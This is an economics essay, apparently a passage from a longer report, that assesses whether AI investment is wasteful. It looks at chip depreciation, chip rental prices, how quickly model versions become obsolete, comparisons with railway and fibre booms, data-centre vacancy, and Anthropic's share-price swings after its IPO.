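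In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". In the same post, which DIY Investor quotes, he wrote that buying Nvidia's products "on a 2-3 yr product cycle" should not lead to longer lives. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reports Burry's estimate that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 27 per cent at Oracle and 21 per cent at Meta. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

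Spending has grown so much that his estimate now looks low on his own assumptions. If three quarters of the hyperscalers' $755 billion goes to equipment, depreciating it over three years instead of six would add about $94 billion a year to their expenses. The 2026 purchases alone would therefore add nearly $190 billion over 2027 and 2028 combined.

But a chip's useful life can be longer than the product cycle, because old chips can keep earning money even if Nvidia releases a better one every year. Dubach reports in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* that Nvidia defended lives of four to six years and replied that older chips still bring in meaningful revenue. Nvidia has an interest in that answer, since customers will pay more for chips that last.

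The accounting analyst Steve Cooper makes a more general reply in *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), pointing out that an accounting life depends on a company's plans. A company that expects to sell a $60,000 server for $30,000 after three years records $10,000 of depreciation a year, the same as one that keeps it for six years until it is worthless. Companies that choose too long a life also have to correct it eventually. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, and recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it was retiring early. Meta lengthened its accounting lives in the same reporting season. Cooper is right that this difference does not prove fraud, but it shows how much depreciation depends on managers' judgement.

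When a server earns its money also matters more than how long it lasts. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early, while companies charge the same depreciation every year. Suppose a server costs $60,000, its rental income after running costs falls by 30 per cent a year, and its owner scraps it after six years. If the owner requires a 10 per cent return, the server's value falls as follows.

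| Value of a $60,000 server at the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a six-year life | $50,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Accounts with a three-year life | $40,000 | $20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Present value of remaining rent | $40,000 | $26,000 | $16,000 | $9,000 |

In this example the server lasts six years, as the company claims, but the company's early profits are still too high, as Burry argues. Whether real chips behave like this depends on how their rents change.

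### What old chips earn

Resale prices would be the most direct evidence, but owners of AI chips seldom sell them. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, calls the market for used AI chips thin and warns that its prices swing with shortages and gluts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, adds that companies rarely move installed racks and that lenders forbid CoreWeave and two similar firms to sell their servers. The best substitute is the new rent a chip earns when its first contract ends.

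Those rents have held up far better than most people expected. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. By mid-October 2026, a separate index of transactions stood at $2.74, while advertised prices were $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. These prices and contracts are strong evidence against the shortest estimates, such as the one or two years that the analyst Richard Jarc suggested to Fortune.

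Rents have risen much more for new chips than for older ones, so rising rents do not show that depreciation is slow. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud providers advertise.

| Median advertised rent per chip-hour | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Chips released from 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older chips | $1.77 | $1.06 |

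The middle group, which includes the A100 and H100, earned 64 per cent as much as the newest chips in 2024 and 29 per cent as much in 2026. That is a relative fall of about 31 per cent a year, close to the rate in the server example. This rate probably overstates depreciation, because better chips joined the newest group over the period. But the rent on the oldest chips fell 40 per cent even in dollar terms, during a shortage. Chips seem to be depreciating quickly, as Burry would expect, but a general rise in prices protects their owners from most of the loss.

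Write-downs would be another sign of trouble. No hyperscaler seems to have announced a large write-down of AI chips in 2026, but American accounting rules make this weak evidence that the chips have held their value. Rajgopal explains that a company has to write down equipment only if the undiscounted cash it expects from a whole group of assets is less than their book value. Suppose servers with a book value of $30 billion will bring in $7.75 billion a year for four years. The company writes nothing down because the total is $31 billion, even though the servers are worth less than $25 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

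### How the shortage could end

In a shortage, a customer who turns down an old chip may get no chip at all. By early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. More expensive memory had also raised the price of new servers, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned purchases. Many older buildings cannot cool the newest racks, so those racks cannot replace the old chips there. Scarce electricity can raise or lower the value of old chips. It leaves new chips sitting in warehouses, but where a building can take them, an old chip uses power that a new one would use more productively.

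An old chip's value today depends on how long its owner expects the shortage to last. Suppose the chip earns $10,000 a year after running costs. If it does so for four years, it is worth about $31,700 at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If the shortage ends after a year and the chip earns $2,000 a year for the remaining three, it is worth only $13,600. This year's rent is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from high rents in 2026 whether a six-year life is realistic.

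Rents could fall because supply catches up or because demand falls short. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that the build-out stays solvent only if demand for tokens roughly doubles every year for four years, a sixteenfold increase. Depending on how fast efficiency improves, the required growth ranges from 1.6 to 2.4 times a year. Burry (2026) expects demand to fall short, arguing in *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III* that a temporary phase of training and benchmarking is distorting chip orders. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that cheap open models, which anyone can run on rented hardware, will keep older chips in use.

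For society, why chip rents fall matters more than how far they fall. A fall caused by extra supply would mostly transfer money from the chips' owners to their customers, while weak demand would leave chips idle.

### Models that never wear out

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, so it doesn't wear out. Its owner loses money only when customers prefer something else. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly this happens on the OpenRouter marketplace, treating each version of a model as a separate asset. They tracked each version's share of the marketplace's revenue from its fourth week, to allow developers time to adopt it. They focused mainly on 62 "frontier" versions, which were among the most capable tenth of models on sale when they launched.

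The median frontier version lost half its share in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20 weeks. After a year, it had about 4 per cent of its original share left. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming in nine weeks but took about seven months to lose half their share of role-play, and their share of translation showed no decline. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so it dominates the average.

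Finding out who took the lost share is hard because competitors release something comparable almost every week, which leaves no quiet periods for comparison. The three economists therefore used older versions as a baseline, assuming that a version at least 26 weeks old stays just as attractive to customers if its price hasn't changed. Under that assumption, if such versions lose share, other products must have improved, and the data show which ones gained.

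By this method, newer versions from rival companies took 84 per cent of the lost share and the same company's newer versions 14 per cent. Price cuts on older versions had almost no effect. When the economists allowed for customers switching more readily between one company's versions, rivals accounted for 79 per cent of the loss and the company's own newer versions for about a third. (These add up to more than 100 per cent because the older version would otherwise have gained some share.) When the economists replaced 26 weeks with anything from 12 to 45, the rivals' part stayed between 76 and 90 per cent. At 52 weeks it fell to 53 per cent, but very few versions in the early data were that old. "Four fifths" is therefore a reasonable approximation.

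### A small share of a much larger market

A model version can lose nearly all its market share and still earn almost as much as before. Suppose it has 10 per cent of a market worth $100 million a year, and so earns $10 million. A year later its share is 0.8 per cent, but the market has grown to $1.2 billion, so it earns $9.6 million. Something similar happened on OpenRouter. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version's revenue was only 8 per cent lower, because the market had grown about twelvefold.

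Zhang and colleagues measure depreciation by market share because growth in the market raises the earnings of old and new versions alike. That increase is a revaluation, like the rise in chip rents. Market share measures an old version's value relative to a new one, but whether a model has paid for itself depends on its earnings in dollars.

The dollar result may not hold outside OpenRouter, whose revenue grew much faster than that of OpenAI or Anthropic. If the market had grown only as fast as those companies, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent in its first year.

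OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, since a developer only has to edit one line of text. Large companies that have carefully tested a model and signed a contract for it probably switch more slowly. Consumer apps probably switch at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, because their owners usually make a new version the default on release day. The economists also checked 277 applications that buy through OpenRouter and found that versions lost share within each application almost as fast as on the whole marketplace. So the decline does not come from a few fast-growing applications that preferred new models. But the 96 per cent rate still applies to customers who can switch easily, and the average across all customers may be lower.

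### How much of the spending replaces what was lost

Gross investment is everything companies spend on new versions. Net investment is what remains after making up for the value that existing versions lost. If the total value of versions, K, grows steadily at a rate g and depreciates at a rate δ, net investment is gK and gross investment is (g + δ)K. Therefore

net investment ÷ gross investment = g/(g + δ)

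A loss of 96 per cent a year corresponds to a continuous rate δ of 3.2. Zhang and colleagues take g, the continuous growth rate of spending, to be between 0.5 and 1.0, or 65 to 170 per cent a year. Net investment is then 14 to 24 per cent of gross, so $76 to $86 of every $100 spent only replaces value that versions have lost. If growth slowed, the replacement share would be larger.

Developing a model also produces data, methods and trained staff that a company can use for its next one. To estimate how long these last, the economists looked at how quickly a company's technical lead over its rivals shrinks after a release. It shrinks by 39 to 50 per cent a year, far more slowly than a model version loses its share. If half of development spending builds these longer-lasting assets, net investment at OpenAI and Anthropic was about two fifths of gross investment in 2025. No company publishes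 the actual proportion, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

### Whether rapid obsolescence is waste

Low net investment is not evidence of waste. A household that eats all its groceries every week has no net investment in food, but the food wasn't wasted. Similarly, a model is worth its cost if its users gain enough in the months before they move on, which depends on how much they use it.

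Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version with a 60 per cent profit margin repays its owner's development cost if its annualised revenue a month after launch is 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. A version that cost $1 billion to develop would need about $3 billion in annualised revenue. The largest developers can plausibly reach that level. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, was about $81 billion in October 2026. Smaller developers may not, and the knowledge they carry into the next model would then have to justify the development cost they don't recover.

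Most of the value that an old model loses passes from its owner to rivals and users, so it is not lost to society. The model can still answer every question it could before, but customers leave for one they prefer. The same paper finds that the gains users don't pay for exceed the profit taken from rivals. The waste comes from models that hardly anyone uses before a better one appears, which is most likely when several companies train similar models.

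Less knowledge carries over from an old chip than from an old model. Nvidia's engineers learn from each design, but a data-centre owner who scraps a chip keeps almost nothing from it. Replacing a working chip makes sense only if the full cost of using a new one is lower than the running cost of the old one, whose purchase price is sunk. Suppose a task costs $0.40 in electricity and upkeep on an old chip, and $0.15 on a new chip plus $0.30 towards its purchase price. The owner should keep the old chip, because the new one costs $0.45 per task in total.

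But if 43 per cent of the new chip's price is economic rent, and suppliers can make more chips, the resources used for the task cost society only about $0.32. Society would gain from replacing the old chip, even though the owner would lose money. High chip prices can therefore keep old chips running for too long, whereas people usually fear that rapid obsolescence wastes chips by retiring them too soon.

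## Measuring overbuilding: idle capacity in railways, fibre and data centres

If demand for AI falls short, some chips will stand idle. Idle capacity is an unreliable measure of waste, because a railway can be busy all day and still have been a mistake, and a cable that is 95 per cent empty may have been worth laying. The British railway boom of the 1840s and the American fibre-optic boom of the 1990s are good tests of the usual measures because both ended long ago.

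### What counts as overbuilding

Overbuilding means building more capacity than customers will use at prices that cover its full cost. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $2 a year to run and $8 a year to pay for its construction, so its full cost is $10 a year. At a price of $10, customers want 60 units, but companies have built 100. The companies cut the price to $4, and customers now use all 100. No capacity is idle, but the companies have overbuilt by 40 units, and every unit earns $6 a year less than its full cost.

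The price cut reduces the waste. If the demand curve is a straight line, the new customers value the last 40 units at $7 each on average, so society loses $3 on each, or $120 a year. If the companies had kept the price at $10 and left the 40 units idle, society would have lost the $8 building cost of each, or $320.

Idle capacity is not always a sign of overbuilding. A company may build before demand arrives because one large project is cheaper than two small ones. The main cost is then the delay before the capacity is used, which matters much less for a long-lived tunnel than for a chip that soon becomes outdated. A company may also build in the wrong place, leaving equipment idle in one region while customers wait for capacity in another.

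Many companies keep spare capacity on purpose. According to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, network planners generally want to add capacity when peak use reaches 70 per cent. If peak traffic is twice the average, average use is only 35 per cent at that point.

None of the usual measures can tell all these cases apart.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of capacity in use | Includes deliberate spare capacity, and misses overbuilding that price cuts have filled |
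| Vacancy, the share of space without a tenant | A tenant can pay for space and not use it |
| Price relative to full cost | A low price today may rise as demand grows |
| Cancelled projects | The builder may have lacked a permit or power rather than customers |
| Sale price of a bankrupt owner's assets | Buyers pay little in a panic, and the price leaves out users' gains |

### The railway mania

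British investors put £43.9 million into railways in 1847, equal to 7.3 per cent of GDP and half of all investment in the country, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). By comparison, the five hyperscalers' spending in 2026 is about 2.4 per cent of American GDP. Parliament had to approve each line, because railway companies needed the power to force landowners to sell. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

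| British railways, calculated from Odlyzko's figures | 1845 | 1848 | 1852 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles open | 2,441 | 5,345 | 7,336 | 10,433 |
| Revenue (£ million) | 6.1 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
| Revenue per mile | £2,499 | £1,833 | £2,045 | £2,530 |
| Revenue as a share of all capital invested | 6.9% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 7.6% |

The railways were hardly overbuilt if we measure overbuilding by use. Odlyzko told Transformer that almost every line built went into service and that revenue covered running expenses.

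The lines look much worse when judged by whether they covered their full cost. Investors at the time could earn about 3 per cent on government bonds and thought 5 per cent a good return on shares, though many hoped for 10 per cent from railways. If running costs took half of revenue, the railways earned about 2.8 per cent on their capital in 1852. The newer lines did worse. Between 1845 and 1852 the companies invested another £180 million and their annual revenue grew by £8.9 million, a return of about 2.5 per cent after running costs.

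Shareholders lost money as a result. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that first sold for £50, rose to £120, and were worth £20 by the end of 1849.

Railway companies kept building even after their shareholders had lost hope. They invested £13.1 million in 1850, more than in any year before 1845, because they had already spent so much that a finished line with a small return seemed better than an abandoned one. This can be sensible if, for example, a line has already cost £800,000, needs another £200,000 and will be worth £500,000 when it opens. Finishing it reduces the total loss from £800,000 to £500,000. Continued construction is therefore poor evidence that the builders still expect to make money.

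Railway companies abandoned many plans before building started. Parliament approved about 9,400 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852, leaving roughly 4,100 miles, over 40 per cent of what Parliament had approved, unopened. Cancellations on this scale suggest that promoters had been far too optimistic, but they also prevented a great deal of waste, because the abandoned lines had used up only the time of surveyors, engineers and lawyers.

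Figures on use also don't show duplication, because two railways between the same towns can both carry passengers. Britain had about 20,000 miles of route by 1914. In 2009 the economic historian Mark Casson designed an alternative network of about 13,000 miles that he thought could have provided much the same service. If he is right, about a third of the actual network was unnecessary. But he worked with hindsight, and his estimate covers everything built up to 1914, including lines from another mania in the 1860s.

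The investors were right that railways would become enormous, but they expected the revenue too soon. Odlyzko calculates that their plans implied revenue of about £60 million a year by the early 1850s, four times what the railways earned in 1852. Revenue had reached £109.4 million by 1905. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, £1 received in 1905 was worth less than 8 pence in 1852, so this later revenue was worth little to the people who had paid for the lines.

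Adding up the revenue that all the plans required would have revealed the problem, because the total was more than 10 per cent of GDP, as much as the country's entire tax bill. The revenue that AI requires is more plausible by this measure. Customers would have to pay $495 billion a year to cover the hyperscalers' purchases up to 2026. That is about 1.6 per cent of American GDP, and many of those customers are in other countries.

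An investment mania can also turn out well. Railway investment had already reached about 2 per cent of GDP in the late 1830s, in a boom that looked just as reckless. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes it as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Forecasters based their predictions for the 1830s lines on counts of existing road and canal traffic, and these proved remarkably accurate. The same method failed badly in the 1840s, after its earlier success had helped persuade investors that railways were safe.

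### The fibre glut

American telecom companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002. Much of the money went into fibre-optic cable for the internet. The spending figures come from Doms's study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*.

Almost everyone in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about tenfold a year. According to Odlyzko, who noticed the error at the time, it was only doubling each year. Over five years, tenfold annual growth multiplies traffic by 100,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 32. Companies also underestimated how much data their existing cables could carry, as better equipment at the ends of the cables allowed each strand of fibre to carry far more.

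Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, reports that there were 19 national networks by 2001 and that almost all of their owners were in bankruptcy in 2002. Sending more data through a working cable cost very little, so competition drove prices very low. Worldwide, the industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt and did not stabilise until 2004. Noam (2006) compares the crisis with the collapse of American savings banks in the 1980s.

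Global Crossing, the company Kupperman named his blog post after, shows how far the value of these networks fell. It listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million, which values all of its shares at about $400 million. The buyer clearly expected very little profit from the cables, but the price leaves out what internet users gained from low charges.

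Estimates of how much fibre was in use seem to contradict each other. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* cites an estimate that 95 per cent of the fibre was dark in 2001, meaning that it carried no data. But eWeek reported a study by the consultancy TeleChoice that called the glut largely a myth. It found that 63 per cent of the routes between major cities were at or near capacity, and that only four major routes had too much capacity.

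A fibre network can be mostly idle and still need more capacity, because the share of strands in use and the load on the connected equipment are different measures. Suppose a cable contains 100 strands, and the owner has connected five of them to equipment that is running at 70 per cent of its capacity. Only 5 per cent of the strands are in use, but planners usually add capacity when equipment reaches that load. The owner can do so by connecting a sixth strand, without digging another trench.

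The first estimate also overstates the waste, because most of the cost of laying cable comes from digging the trench and installing the duct. Suppose, with invented figures, that this work costs $100,000 a mile and each strand adds $200. A cable with 100 strands then costs $120,000 a mile. If 95 strands are never used, the owner has wasted $19,000 a mile, or about 16 per cent of the cost. The waste is much larger if several companies dig trenches along the same route when one would have been enough.

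Some analysts thought the fibre had been laid ahead of demand and that traffic would grow to use it. Optics & Photonics News' *Too Much Fiber?* reported a forecast that traffic would double every year for the rest of the decade. If 5 per cent of the strands were in use at the start, annual doubling would fill them all in a little over four years. If the capacity of each strand also doubled every two years, filling them would take more than eight years.

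Miles of unused fibre remain in the ground across the United States, much of it laid by telecom companies during the 1990s boom and never connected, according to Communications of the ACM. Yet many companies are now laying more. The property company CBRE (2026) counts over 20,000 route miles of new fibre projects announced in 2026 to connect AI data centres, many of them outside the traditional corridors, so at least part of the old fibre was in the wrong place. It is hard to establish how much of the rest came into use, and when, because the Federal Communications Commission stopped publishing its annual fibre count in 1998, just as the boom took off.

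### Estimates of the waste itself

Hogendorn tried to find out how many of the 19 networks were physically separate. Many companies had bought the right to use space in another company's duct, typically for up to 20 years, or had swapped such rights with a rival. If one company digs a 10,000-mile route and four others lease space in it, the five companies report 50,000 miles in total. Hogendorn used company filings, press releases and maps to separate the miles each company owned from those it shared.

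Most of the miles that companies added between 1998 and 2000 were shared. Three large new networks (Qwest, Level 3 and Williams) and upgrades by AT&T and WorldCom accounted for most of the new digging. Ownership of network miles was as concentrated as in a market with eight equal competitors. Hogendorn concludes that companies leased and swapped too much capacity but did not dig too many routes.

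This is good evidence that less labour and material was wasted than the number of bankruptcies suggests. It doesn't prove that little was wasted, because route mileage doesn't show whether a route was worth its cost. Hogendorn thinks the owned routes were "probably much closer to viability" than the total, but eight competitors is still a lot by the standards of earlier networks.

Doms used a Federal Reserve model to study American companies' spending on all information technology. The model estimates the amount of equipment that companies should want given its user cost, which was falling by about 7 per cent a year in the late 1990s because computers were getting cheaper. Investment was about 6 per cent above the model's prediction in 1998. In 1999 it grew by 20.5 per cent, against a predicted 14.7 per cent, which put it about 11 per cent above the predicted level. In 2001 the model predicted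 a rise of 7.9 per cent, but investment fell by 7.8 per cent. Most of the boom was therefore a sensible response to cheaper equipment, and the excess was concentrated in its last two years.

Doms also looked for waste in productivity figures. If companies had bought a lot of useless equipment, growth in output per hour should have slowed. Instead it rose from 1.4 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995 to 3.1 per cent between 1995 and 2003. This test works better for the economy as a whole than for a single industry. Telecom companies' capital spending in 2000 was only a little over 1 per cent of GDP, so they could have wasted a large part of it without much effect on national productivity.

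Other evidence does point to telecoms. Doms estimates that telecoms accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in technology spending in 2001. McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* blames an unsustainable surge in 2000 on communications companies' excessive profit expectations.

The economists Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller argued in 2007 that the internet boom may have produced too few start-ups. Nearly half of the start-ups in their sample survived for five years, a rate at least as high as in other new industries. Investors believed that only one very large company could win each market, so they gave huge sums to a few and neglected smaller businesses that might have made a modest profit. An industry can therefore waste money on each company and still have too few of them. Their argument is harder to apply to fibre or data centres,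 where even a small entrant must pay for a large facility.

### Data centres in 2026

The usual measures show no glut of American data centres today. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) reports that capacity in eight large markets reached 10,903 megawatts in the first half of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, but only 1.4 per cent of it was vacant. That left 148 megawatts for new tenants, less than a single model campus would use. Tenants had already committed to more than 80 per cent of the capacity under construction.

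According to JLL, another property company, vacancy across North America is 1 per cent and tenants have committed to 95 per cent of the 66 gigawatts under construction (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*). JLL's total exceeds CBRE's 7.5 gigawatts mainly because it includes newer markets such as West Texas and Ohio. Both companies earn fees from property deals and so benefit from a confident market, but they would find it hard to hide large numbers of empty buildings.

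Vacancy is higher elsewhere. World Property Journal's *Global AI Demand Drives Data Center Crunch, Construction Boom* (2026) reports that CBRE's average for 16 markets worldwide was 6.7 per cent in the first quarter, down from 8.3 per cent a year earlier. Cawley's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that vacancy was still falling in November.

Prices also suggest that little capacity is idle. Asking rents for data-centre space rose 4 to 8 per cent in the first half of the year, depending on the size of the space, and rents on Nvidia's H100 chips have risen too. Cloud companies also have a backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion in orders, although part of it depends on AI companies finding customers of their own.

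A low vacancy rate shows that tenants are paying for the space, but not that they are using it. If a tenant rents 100 megawatts and draws 60, the other 40 are idle but don't count as vacant. CBRE reports that more landlords now require tenants to pay for at least 60 to 85 per cent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Landlords would have little reason to require this if every tenant always used nearly all its power.

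Some capacity is idle because another essential part is missing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in for lack of powered space. Converting an older building to liquid cooling can take more than six months, and in buildings without it, a few racks of AI chips may use all the available power and leave much of the floor empty. The empty floor costs society little because power is the scarce resource, but an idle chip costs more because it loses value while in storage. If rents on older chips fall by about 31 per cent a year relative to new ones, a chip loses roughly 17 per cent of its value during six months in a warehouse.

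Cancelled projects have also been a poor guide to demand. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. Many investors took this as a sign of a glut, but by October 2026 Microsoft was short of capacity. Innis (2026) reported in *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* that data-centre construction in the main North American markets fell in late 2025 for the first time since 2020. Project delays caused the fall, and construction has since reached a new record. Local opposition is still stalling projects that have willing tenants.

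China provides the clearest example of idle AI data centres. MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese media, reported in March 2025 that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments had encouraged a rush of projects, and inexperienced companies had built many of them in remote places with cheap electricity, for training models. Demand then moved towards answering users' questions, which developers wanted to do at sites closer to the users. The figure is an upper estimate and more than a year old, but it is still a useful warning that some computing capacity can sit idle while the best AI chips are scarce, as they were in China at the time.

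### How full data centres could become a glut

Vacancy rates cover only existing data centres, but a glut would come from those still under construction. Existing railway lines likewise showed no sign of trouble in 1845, when revenue per mile was higher than in either of the previous two years. By 1848 the network had more than doubled, and although total revenue had risen by 61 per cent, revenue per mile had fallen by 27 per cent.

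The United States has about 50 gigawatts of data centres, and another 66 gigawatts are under construction across North America. If builders finish all of it, demand will have to grow by about 130 per cent to keep vacancy as low as it is now.

| Growth in demand by the time the projects open | Demand | Idle share of 116 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74 gigawatts | 36% |
| 100% | 99 gigawatts | 15% |
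| 130% | 114 gigawatts | 2% |

In the middle row, demand doubles and the industry still has 17 gigawatts of idle capacity, equal to about 85 model campuses.

Better chips make new data centres harder to fill, as better equipment did for fibre. If the new centres do twice as much computing per unit of electricity, total computing capacity will rise about 3.6-fold. Tenants who sign now are mostly contracting for space that will open in 2028, so demand for computing would have to nearly double each year until then to fill it. That is possible, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, though its growth is now slowing. Steele reports that JLL expects vacancy to stay near zero through 2028.

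Signed leases protect landlords more than society. A lease reflects a tenant's forecast that it will need the space, and if the forecast is wrong, the tenant bears the loss while the building stands idle. Hyperscalers account for 59 per cent of demand and could probably keep paying rent on space they didn't need. Smaller cloud companies and AI developers account for another 18 per cent, and CBRE warns that some AI companies with short histories may be unable to honour long leases. In the fibre bust, bankruptcy courts frequently cancelled long-term rights to use cables.

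Leases between AI companies could also make demand look larger than it is, just as shared ducts made the fibre networks look larger. JLL says that AI developers rent capacity from hyperscalers, which rent some from smaller cloud companies. If all three companies in such a chain report the same 100 megawatts as their own, total demand appears to be 300 megawatts.

If there is a glut, companies can move their chips to a better site, but this helps only if someone elsewhere has power and customers for them, and the chips lose value during the search. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that the power contracts and the location may lose their value along with the chips.

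Vacancy would probably be one of the last measures to show overbuilding, because tenants would keep paying for space they did not need until their leases ended or they went bankrupt. Before that, they would try to sublet it, so the rents they accepted would be an earlier sign.

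## Share-price bubbles: what a crash destroys and how bubbles are tested for

A share is a claim on a company's future income, so its price can halve without any damage to chips or buildings. This limits the use of share prices as an early warning of waste, even though they react to bad news long before tenants start subletting empty data centres.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). Five days later they closed below the offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). By 4 December they were 45 per cent above the offer price (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026).

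| Anthropic's shares | Price | Value of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $1.47 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.16 trillion |

The last column assumes 18 billion shares, including those the company has promised but not yet issued. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that the first trade valued the company at just over $2 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. The company therefore lost more than $500 billion of market value in five days and gained almost $700 billion in the next ten, although the chips it rents could do the same work throughout.

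Some of these movements had little to do with Anthropic. Its shares fell during a wider sell-off in which Nvidia had its worst week since 2008. Nvidia's shares then rose by nearly 30 per cent in a day after the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose an early investor paid $10 for an Anthropic share and sold it in the first trade for $111.50. The buyer panicked and sold it five days later for $81.91 to someone who will keep it. Let F be the present value of all the income the last owner will receive from the share.

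| Gain or loss per share | Formula | If F = $120 | If F = $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investor | 111.50 − 10 | +$101.50 | +$101.50 |
| First buyer | 81.91 − 111.50 | −$29.59 | −$29.59 |
| Last owner | F − 81.91 | +$38.09 | −$41.91 |
| **All three** | **F − 10** | **+$110** | **+$30** |

The two selling prices cancel out of the total gain, which depends only on what the early investor put in and what the company eventually pays out. The prices determine how the three investors divide that gain. If F turns out to be $40, the last owner has overpaid, but a lower price would only have moved that loss to the seller.

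Most shareholders did not trade during those weeks. For them, a fall in price is a loss on paper, and the matching gain goes to people who have yet to buy. A retired couple about to sell their shares can afford less, while a young worker saving for a pension can buy the same future income for less money.

New shares are different because the money goes to the company. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion from its offering and can spend it on computing, which will use real resources. This was only about 6 per cent of the company's value at the offer price, and the other 94 per cent was not money that anyone had spent.

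A price can also fall because investors have learned something true. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell 8 per cent and CoreWeave's fell 12 per cent. One reason was a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at roughly $50 billion for two months, about 20 per cent below the company's expectations. If demand for AI is weaker than expected, some data centres may turn out to be a waste. The lower share prices would then reflect that waste rather than cause it, so adding the fall in share prices to the cost of the data centres would count the same loss twice.

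### How far dot-com shares exceeded investment

After the dot-com boom, paper losses were far larger than the amount of capital wasted. Companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost about $5 trillion of market value between March 2000 and October 2002, equal to half of America's annual GDP at the time. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, put the rise in information technology investment during the boom at about 2 per cent of GDP, or $200 billion a year at its peak. Even if three years of extra spending at that peak rate had been entirely wasted, the waste would have been $600 billion, about an eighth of the paper loss.

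Most of the equipment made businesses more productive, so not all of the spending was useless. But internet start-ups also spent heavily on advertising and staff, which statisticians don't count as investment.

AI companies spend far more on physical equipment than most dot-com companies did, but their paper gains are much larger than that spending. In November, Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that investors had added about $19 trillion to the value of AI-related companies. That is about 14 times what the five hyperscalers will have spent on long-lived assets from 2024 to 2026. Most of the wealth a crash could erase would therefore be paper gains rather than equipment.

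### How a crash can cause a recession

A crash does real damage if it puts people out of work. Shareholders who feel poorer spend less, so restaurants and builders have fewer customers and lay off staff. Nobody receives the meals and houses those workers would have produced, so this loss has no matching gain.

To estimate how a crash would affect spending, economists start with how much wealth households might lose. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* considers a fall in American share prices from about 40 times companies' earnings to 30 times. Households would lose $10 trillion. Because they typically cut spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, they would spend $200 billion less.

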